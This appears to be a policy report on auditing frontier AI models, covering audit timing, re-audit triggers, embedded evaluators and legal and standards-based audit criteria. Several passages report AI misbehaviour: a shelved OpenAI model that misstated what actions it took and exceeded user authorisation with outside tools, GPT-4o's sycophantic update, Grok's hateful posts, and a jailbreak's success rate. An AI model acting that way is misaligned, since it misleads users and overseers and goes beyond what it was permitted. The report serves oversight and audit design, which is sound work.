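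If an early checkpoint can already carry out a difficult cyberattack, the final version probably can too, so the company has good reason to start preparing safeguards. If the checkpoint fails at the attack, further training may still give it the ability. Behaviour such as deception can become more or less common with further training, so the auditor has to test for it again in the final version.

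Outside testers seldom get enough time to test the final version properly. Some told Axios in July 2026 that their time had fallen from weeks to days. Testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so ten days of access can amount to much less than ten days of testing. Chan attributes the short access periods to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

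A practical compromise is to run the full set of tests on an early checkpoint and repeat a smaller set on the final version. The smaller set should include behaviour, safeguards and any ability that came close to a threshold the first time. The developer can help by freezing the final version a few weeks before launch, although this means launching a slightly older model. The auditor should state which checkpoint each result came from, so that readers don't mistake tests of an earlier version for tests of the one the company sells.

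### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release can lead a company to cancel a planned launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

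Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it exceeded what they had authorised by continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead.

Both faults concern behaviour, so an audit limited to dangerous capabilities could have missed them. Jain's comparison with the predecessor shows an outsider whether the model got better or worse, but not how good it must be for release. If the next model is slightly more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra but slightly less honest than Astra's predecessor, the comparison doesn't settle whether OpenAI should release it.

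The case is evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. We can infer little from it about whether an outside auditor could have done so, since OpenAI both ran the tests and made the decision. Cancelling the release also doesn't end the risks METR described, because the weights still exist. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. An auditor could check this by asking which staff and automated systems still had access to GPT-6.1 Astra after September.

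### After release and at retirement

After release, the company can still repair the model, add a filter, limit access or withdraw it, although it cannot recall weights it has published. Later audits and continuous monitoring can find new faults, but this is useful only if somebody acts on the findings.

Public evidence of such action is scarce. Casper, Singh and two co-authors examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

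That leaves 25 significant findings with a visible response. The true number is probably higher, because the study would count a company as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. But a customer deciding whether to keep using a model cannot rely on an unannounced fix. The study documented some uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

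A company's response to an audit finding is easier to trace if the evaluator names the affected version and the decision the finding bears on. The company can do little with a report that "the model sometimes deceives users." If the evaluator reports that a named version misstates its actions when it has access to email, the company can fix the fault or remove that access, and the evaluator can retest the same version.

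Withdrawing a model from a company's public service ends misuse through that service, but METR points out that the weights remain a target for theft as long as the company has them. The auditor of a retired model therefore needs to know whether the company deleted or stored the weights, who can still access them, and whether any internal system still runs on the model.

### The commitments of December 2026

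SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors. In September 2026, the six companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no dates for its four commitments, but the White House published some dates on 3 December after meeting with the companies.

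| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A session of independent board members on compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

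Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", without specifying which models the auditor will examine, whether they include unreleased ones, or what counts as safe.

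The statement is more specific about the controls, which should ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could turn that into a criterion, and it is an obvious first choice after the Hugging Face breach. But the companies have until the end of January to set their minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no agreed standard to audit against. A company could also keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor first sees each new model on the day of its release.

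## How long findings stay valid and what triggers a new audit

An auditor can report only on the system as it was during the audit, even with access to the model well before its release, and any part of the system can change afterwards. The developer may retrain the model behind the invented hospital chatbot, or the hospital may reword the system prompt or loosen the filter to let through doses of common painkillers. If the hospital adds a tool for booking appointments, a wrong answer can send a patient to the wrong clinic as well as misinform them. Even without these changes, the chatbot that passed in January failed in June, because real patients asked different questions than the nurses had.

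The January finding is still true of the nurses' questions, but as time passes it becomes weaker evidence of how the chatbot currently behaves. How quickly this happens depends on which part of the system the finding concerns.

### Three rhythms of review

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of review to the pace of change. Governance, safety culture, security and incident procedures change slowly, so an auditor can examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident can trigger a review of whether the company applied its controls and made reasonable decisions. API behaviour, settings and users' habits change fastest, so they want automated monitoring that logs changes and raises an alarm when the system departs from what the auditor approved.

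At the hospital, the auditor might review the complaints procedure every January, repeat the 500 questions whenever the developer supplies a new model, and set up a program to ask the chatbot 50 questions every night. The three checks support each other. For example, the program can't detect whether anyone at the hospital reads its alarms, but the auditor can find out in January.

Besides the pace of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a change affects risk, how uncertain the evidence is and how much assurance the audit is meant to give. For example, the controls on who can copy a model's weights may rarely change, but one lapse could be irreversible, which is a reason to check them more than once a year.

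### Findings that state when they lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. If one of those changes occurs, the certificate is no longer fully valid until an auditor has reviewed the change. A simpler option is to give the certificate an expiry date.

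For the hospital, such a finding might read: "In January, 0.6% of answers to 500 questions written by nurses were unsafe. This holds until 31 December for the present model, prompt, leaflets and filter, and for patients who write much as the nurses did." A program can check the first four conditions by comparing the files in use with the audited ones. The last condition takes more work to check because someone has to read a sample of patients' questions, but it is the only one that would have failed by June.

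METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) limits its conclusion to a specific date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, so its finding of low risk does not cover Anthropic's models as of November.

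Other industries already have conditional approvals. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously. An aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers may update their systems far more often, and changes in a model's behaviour can be subtle or gradual.

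### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Testers can easily misread changes in behavior between versions of a model, as an early attempt to measure them shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

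An earlier test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check, even when it wrote out the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the earlier test gave no evidence of a loss of ability.

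Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, testing GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the level of chance, because the June version called almost everything composite. The 33-point drop was still large, though much smaller than the original 95 points. The March score is also too high for a model that always answers "prime", which would get 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor may have found otherwise because they used harder composites, leaving out any number with a factor below 30.

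An auditor who monitored GPT-4 with the original 500 questions would have reported a collapse in accuracy, while one who used only composite numbers would have reported a great improvement from the same update. A test for drift therefore needs questions with different correct answers, or it may measure only a change in the answer the model guesses most often.

The paper's other results are easier to interpret. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put extra quotation marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that this doesn't measure whether the code was correct, but a product that ran the code automatically would still have broken. GPT-4 also became harder to manipulate. With a popular jailbreak, the March version directly answered 78% of 100 sensitive questions and the June version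 31%. By June, an audit from March would have overstated how often GPT-4's code ran without editing and understated its resistance to that jailbreak.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch, all under the same name. It finished rolling out another update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

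OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Measuring whether users like the answers is a poor test for flattery, because flattery can raise the score.

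OpenAI reviewed the update before launch, so a better trigger would have made no difference. The review had no criterion for sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. An auditor could have turned that guidance into a requirement that the new version not endorse users' false beliefs or harmful plans more often than the old one. Testing for this would probably have caught the fault, since it quickly became obvious in use.

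The test would have had to use the finished update, because OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise.

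### The Grok instructions of July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on the evening of 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect a post's tone and context in its answer, so it echoed extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

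The model had not changed, so an auditor who waited for a new model, or who retested the existing one without the added instructions, would have found nothing. Any change in the instructions the model receives should trigger a new audit. A program can detect such changes by comparing the complete instructions that reach the model with those the auditor approved. Monitoring only the official prompt file would miss instructions that other code adds afterwards, as happened here. The criterion could be that Grok must not produce hateful posts when users bait it, and the auditor would have to test this on the live bot in threads that already contain extremist posts.

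Fortune (2025) reported in February that users had found an earlier change to Grok's instructions, a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see it because xAI kept the prompt public, and the company removed the line after they complained. This kind of check works only if someone looks and the published prompt is complete.

According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had changed the system prompt again by 15 July, after the earlier repair that month, because Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. Even the most thorough audit of Grok on 6 July would have missed all of this.

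### Counting the releases between two annual audits

New models also arrive faster than auditors can examine them. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release about 30 models a year, or about 22 if the seven weeks run from the first release to the fourth and so contain only three intervals.

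If an auditor examines all of Google's current models on 1 January and returns a year later, at this pace Google will have released 22 to 30 more, or one every 12 to 17 days. Spending two weeks on each release would take the auditor 44 to 60 weeks a year. At $300,000 per review, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit, the reviews would cost $6.6 million to $9 million. Axios reported in July 2026 that benchmarks for security skills were also becoming too expensive to build because they used more and more computing power.

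Seven weeks is a short period to extrapolate from, and Google may not keep up this pace. But the count leaves out updates like GPT-4o's, which came without a new name, and every change to a prompt or filter. An annual audit, which Illinois has written into law, is better suited to a company's procedure for approving releases. The auditor can sample the year's releases and check whether the company followed the procedure each time. For the models themselves, somebody has to decide which changes need a full audit and which need only a quick test.

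### What counts as a material change

A material change is one large enough that an earlier finding may no longer hold. Financial auditors use monetary thresholds for this. Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed equivalent yet, such as how much a model's abilities must grow before it needs a new certificate. Five possible triggers for a new audit each produce different false alarms and miss different material changes.

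| Trigger | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | GPT-4o and Grok in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Long training that leaves the audited behaviour unchanged | New prompts, filters or tools | Would probably have missed both |
| Change in test scores | Chance variation, or a one-sided test | Anything the tests don't measure | Needed a sycophancy test for GPT-4o and tests of the live bot for Grok |
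| New tools or permissions | A harmless tool, such as a calculator | Worse behaviour with the same tools | Would have missed both |
| Growth in users | More people doing the same things | The same number of people doing new things | Would have missed both |
| Incidents | Complaints without a new fault | Harm that nobody reports | Would have caught both, after release |

Computing power is an attractive trigger for an audit because a company can measure it before it knows what a model can do. Quartz (2026) describes a legislative proposal by Anthropic that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). This threshold would determine which models the rules cover. An auditor deciding when to repeat an audit would need to know how much training the company had added since the last one. The amount of added training is still a weak guide,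 because a change of settings can raise a model's scores without further training, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Test scores are closer to what the auditor cares about, but they vary by chance. Suppose the hospital puts 500 new questions to its chatbot every week and calls the auditor when more than five answers are unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe answers stays at 0.6%, the hospital will still call the auditor in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year. If the rate doubles to 1.2%, the hospital will miss the change in about 45% of weeks but will very probably catch it within a month. It can reduce both errors by asking more questions.

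A model's tools and permissions limit how much damage it can do, and new ones are easy to detect. An auditor can avoid many false alarms by asking what would happen if the model used a new tool as badly as possible. A calculator could produce a wrong number, but a tool that deletes files could destroy a database. The addition of tools or permissions is probably the best single trigger for a new audit of an agent, though it would miss a model that had become more reckless with the tools it already had.

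The number of users matters most for rare faults. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day will produce a dangerous one about every 100 days, and a service that gives ten million will produce about ten a day. What people use a system for can also change while the number of users stays the same. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI recognised that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A fault that would be a nuisance in a programming assistant can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Auditors should therefore track both how many people use a system and what they use it for.

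An incident is good evidence that something needs attention, but it comes too late for the people it harmed. Complaints alone are less reliable evidence. In 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor mention as one possible explanation that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the longer they use it.

Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower a model's refusal rate by one percentage point, an alarm set for a two-point drop will never go off if the tester compares each version only with the one before. The tester should instead compare each version with the one the auditor last examined, which would reveal the ten-point drop.

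It also matters who decides that a change is small. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but they also warn auditors not to overreact to them. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. A company that reports only changes it considers material would have left out this update. The auditor needs a log of every change, including those the company considered minor, and should examine a sample of them.

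The most workable arrangement combines several triggers. Any change to the weights, instructions, filters or tools would trigger a short automated test of the whole product. A new permission with serious consequences, a marked shift in the results or a serious incident would require a human auditor. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "serious" or "marked", but misjudging a small change does less harm when every change gets at least a quick test.

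### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Outside auditors lose time whenever they have to negotiate access to a new version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would assess the training process as well as finished models, so they could notice a new reward signal while the company was still testing it.

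Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. They can also talk to staff, which may save more time than access to files, because an engineer can explain in a minute which of last week's changes might affect safety. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

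OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. When the company changes the model, an assessor with an employee's access can start work the same day, while one whose access covers only one investigation must first request access again.

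The public may receive evaluators' findings late or only in part, even when the evaluators learn them quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out quickly, on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state that the company had made redactions. An outsider would have trouble checking whether those conclusions still hold in January, because the evidence that might have changed is partly hidden.

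Permanent access also has a drawback that grows with time. Chiodo warns that evaluators who share an office with the staff become their friends and find it harder to criticise them. And six people cannot study every change in depth, so they still need a rule for choosing which ones to examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists embedded evaluators and "testing and auditing" as separate principles for legislation, which suggests that he sees the evaluators as an addition to ordinary audits. Ordinary audits would be needed in any case for products that other companies build, because an evaluator in Anthropic's office won't see, for example, a hospital loosen the filter on its chatbot.

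## Where audit criteria come from

Evaluators inside a company see evidence sooner than other auditors, but they still need requirements to compare it with. For language models, these requirements come from laws, technical standards and the developers' own promises. Assurance professionals, such as accountants who check a company's information for outsiders, have a test for whether a requirement is good enough to audit against.

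The test is part of ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board for checking things other than historical financial accounts, such as carbon emissions. The table applies its five qualities of suitable criteria to the invented hospital's rule that at most 1% of its chatbot's answers may be unsafe.

| Quality | Meaning | The hospital's 1% rule |
|---|---|---|
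| Relevance | The result helps readers make a decision | Good: patients want to know whether the answers are safe |
| Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change that decision | Weak: a chatbot that leaked medical records could pass |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Depends on a shared definition of "unsafe" |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | Doubtful if the hospital chose 1% after measuring 0.6% |
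| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | Good |

ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria that a company writes for itself get no such presumption, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The distinction is hard to apply to AI because several new laws leave companies to write most of the requirements.

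### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

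The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first meets the definition later has 90 days before its audit duty starts. If the six companies keep their promise to the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026, they will do so a year before the act requires it.

Each year, the auditor checks the company's compliance with one section of the act. Under that section, the company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the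 audit covers it only if the company's framework also includes it.

The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied", a term the act does not define. Suppose a company promises 12 safety tests for each of its eight models and runs all but one of the 96. Many readers would still consider the omission serious if the missing test checked whether the company's most capable model would help with biological weapons. One auditor could report substantial compliance where another would not, which makes this criterion unreliable in ISAE 3000's sense. The act reduces the problem by also requiring the auditor to describe and explain every material deviation, so a reader could learn about the missing test and disagree with the overall verdict.

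The auditor must also assess in detail the company's internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to make sure staff follow its rules, such as requiring a named manager to approve each release. The assessment must cover whether the company has designated senior people to carry out the framework and given them the authority to do so. If the head of safety can advise against a release but cannot stop it, that would be worth reporting even if every release that year had gone well.

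Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company can also redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or security. The auditor sees the full text, but a reader could learn that the company complied with its framework without being able to see the framework's most important threshold.

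The act's criteria are relevant to very large disasters but incomplete for almost all other harms. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. This definition would exclude Grok's antisemitic posts and the chatbots' wrong answers about voting. It would also exclude harm to 60 people in 60 unrelated conversations, because that is not a single incident.

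### California, New York and an audit that disappeared

Illinois took most of its requirements from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the same size limits and ten topics. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The bill also requires large developers to follow their frameworks but does not require an audit. One of the topics is the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a company could address this by explaining that it does its own assessments.

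Sources disagree about whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires audits. A December 2025 summary on Mondaq lists an annual independent audit among large developers' duties, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit obligations. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law omits the audit, and the law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in either California or New York.

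New York's law, as enacted, does not require an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the ten sections in the codified version creates an audit duty. The reports that mention one match the earlier bill.

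New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's and Illinois's. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while the other two states only require it to describe how the company "approaches" them. An auditor whom a New York developer hires voluntarily could therefore fault a framework for being too brief. A state office can also make rules to implement the act, including additional reporting requirements. The act does not mention audits as something these rules can require, so a rule imposing one would probably face a legal challenge.

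All three laws allow the state to fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes its published commitments legally enforceable. None sets a minimum for what the company must commit to. The rules on who must publish what are fairly neutral, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. ISAE 3000's presumption in favour of legal criteria should therefore cover the duty to have a framework, but not its contents.

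### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The Commission can therefore now enforce EU audit criteria for these models, while the Illinois audit is still more than a year away.

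The Act's wording is general, so independent experts drafted a more detailed code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the code also informs how the Commission judges the alternative methods of companies that have not signed.

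Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, 2025). They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, drawing on sources such as past incidents and information about similar models. This requirement makes the code more complete than the state laws. A signatory that considered only the four named risks would break the code, even if its tests for them were excellent.

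For each risk, the company gathers information, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before putting the model on the EU market, and run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life. The full tests must use elicitation methods that at least match the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute notes that the methods must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use, so a company cannot treat a low score from a poor test harness as adequate evidence of safety.

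The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company has shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one or cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company may have to give evaluators access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators assess risks from the model, but the code does not require them to audit the whole company.

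The company must send its risk assessment to the AI Office in a model report by the time the model goes on the market. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it files an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. It must update the report when something materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. If the company makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

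These deadlines are easy to audit, but whether a risk is "acceptable" is much harder to audit, because each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. GovAI sees a related problem in biology, where providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their evaluations are hard to compare. Both criticisms concern reliability and neutrality. A taxonomy would help an auditor find a company's choices, but the auditor would need another criterion to judge whether any of them was wrong.

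Official guidance can make the code more precise without changing it. The code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) turned this measure into a detailed checklist, based on a legal reading of the text and on practice in other safety-critical industries. Auditors who use the same checklist are more likely to agree on whether a provider has allocated these responsibilities. The checklist is only a recommendation, so a provider that ignores an item has not necessarily broken the code.

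### What ISO and NIST standards let an auditor check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An auditor can check whether an organisation has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself, and corrects what it finds. The organisation must also list the controls it uses and justify leaving out any control listed in the standard's annex. Most of the evidence comes from documents and interviews, and auditors have decades of experience with similar standards for quality and information security. The criteria do well on reliability and neutrality.

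They are much less complete for a reader who wants to know how a model behaves. The standard applies to organisations of any size that develop or use almost any kind of AI, so it could hardly set one error rate to suit both a medical chatbot and a film recommender. Instead, each organisation decides which risks to accept. Suppose the hospital's policy allows 5% unsafe answers. The hospital tests the chatbot every month, finds that 3% of answers are unsafe, and reviews the result at a management meeting. It could meet the standard, even though the chatbot failed the June audit with the same rate.

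Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certification covers how the company manages AI, not what Claude tells users, so Claude's errors on voting questions don't contradict it. An auditor could connect the two by asking whether Anthropic had identified wrong voting information as a risk in its management system and what it had done about it.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Its outcomes concern the technology more directly than most of ISO's requirements do. For example, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results apply beyond the conditions of development. A companion document from 2024 covers generative AI and suggests many actions for risks such as false information and help with weapons.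 An auditor can ask for evidence of each outcome, but NIST leaves the organisation to decide what level of reliability is enough. NIST's later guidance on automated benchmarks helps an auditor judge whether a company ran and reported a test properly, but not whether the score was good.

Standards can also become binding indirectly. Signatories of the EU code may rely on international standards to the extent that they cover the code's provisions, and the three state laws require companies to describe how they incorporate standards into their frameworks. If a developer writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an Illinois auditor will have to check whether it does.

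### Keeping a promise and making a good one

An audit against a company's own framework can assess adherence, meaning whether the company did what it promised, or adequacy, meaning whether the promise was good enough. The EU code requires both assessments at least once a year, and sooner if signatories have reason to think that adherence or adequacy has materially weakened, but the signatories do the assessments themselves.

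The two can favour different developers. Suppose one developer promises three safety tests per model and runs all three, while another promises ten and runs nine. An adherence audit would favour the first, although the second ran three times as many tests. State fines add to the incentive to promise little, since a company does not break its framework by skipping a test it never promised.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that outsiders regularly check whether companies follow their safety frameworks. They expect such reviews to make compliance more likely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, possible leaks of sensitive information and damage to a company's reputation. They offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for practical questions such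 as who does the review and what the public learns from it. The reviews would provide information that readers of a published framework usually lack, namely whether staff followed it. They would not correct the incentive to promise little, since the framework itself is the criterion.

To judge adequacy, an auditor needs criteria from another source. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) provides seven criteria, with 21 indicators, and grades each criterion from A to F. The criteria include how credible it is that following the framework would keep risk acceptable, how feasible its commitments are, and how much outside scrutiny it allows. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) applied a more detailed set of 65 criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies, which scored between 8% and 35%.

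Such a percentage depends on which practices the graders include and how they weight them, so 35% does not mean that a framework removes 35% of the risk. The scores show that these companies could follow their frameworks perfectly and still fall far short of what outside specialists recommend. Even basic provisions vary. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that one framework required independent security audits for its more capable models, another mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and others did not mention audits at all. Auditors can compare a real framework with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a more complete framework written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the EU code.

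Vague wording makes adherence almost automatic. A developer might cover one of the ten topics in the state laws by writing, "We use third parties to assess catastrophic risk where appropriate," and then release a model without any outside testing. If the auditor asks why, a manager can reply that the company did not consider testing appropriate because the model resembled the last one. The auditor can ask for a record of that decision, but an email written on the day of release would be enough. The company could give the same answer for every model it releases without breaking its promise.

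Suppose a company promises, "Before each release, an outside team will test the final version for at least ten working days, and we will publish any exception and its reason." The auditor can compare the date the team received the model with the release date, and check that the team received the same version that was released. The company can't break this promise without leaving evidence. Before the audit starts, the auditor should ask what the company would have to do to break each promise. If nobody can think of anything, the auditor should report that the promise is untestable, not that the company kept it.

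The date of the promise also matters. Under the state laws, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could loosen a requirement in May, release a model in June that would have failed the old one, and truthfully report that it had followed its framework all year. The auditor therefore needs every version from the year and should list any requirement the company removed shortly before it would have mattered.

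| Source | Who wrote the criterion | How specific it is | How fast it can change | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Legislature, with the company writing the framework | Exact on reports and dates, loose on safety | New legislation; the company can change its framework at any time | Harm below the catastrophic limit; minimum safeguards |
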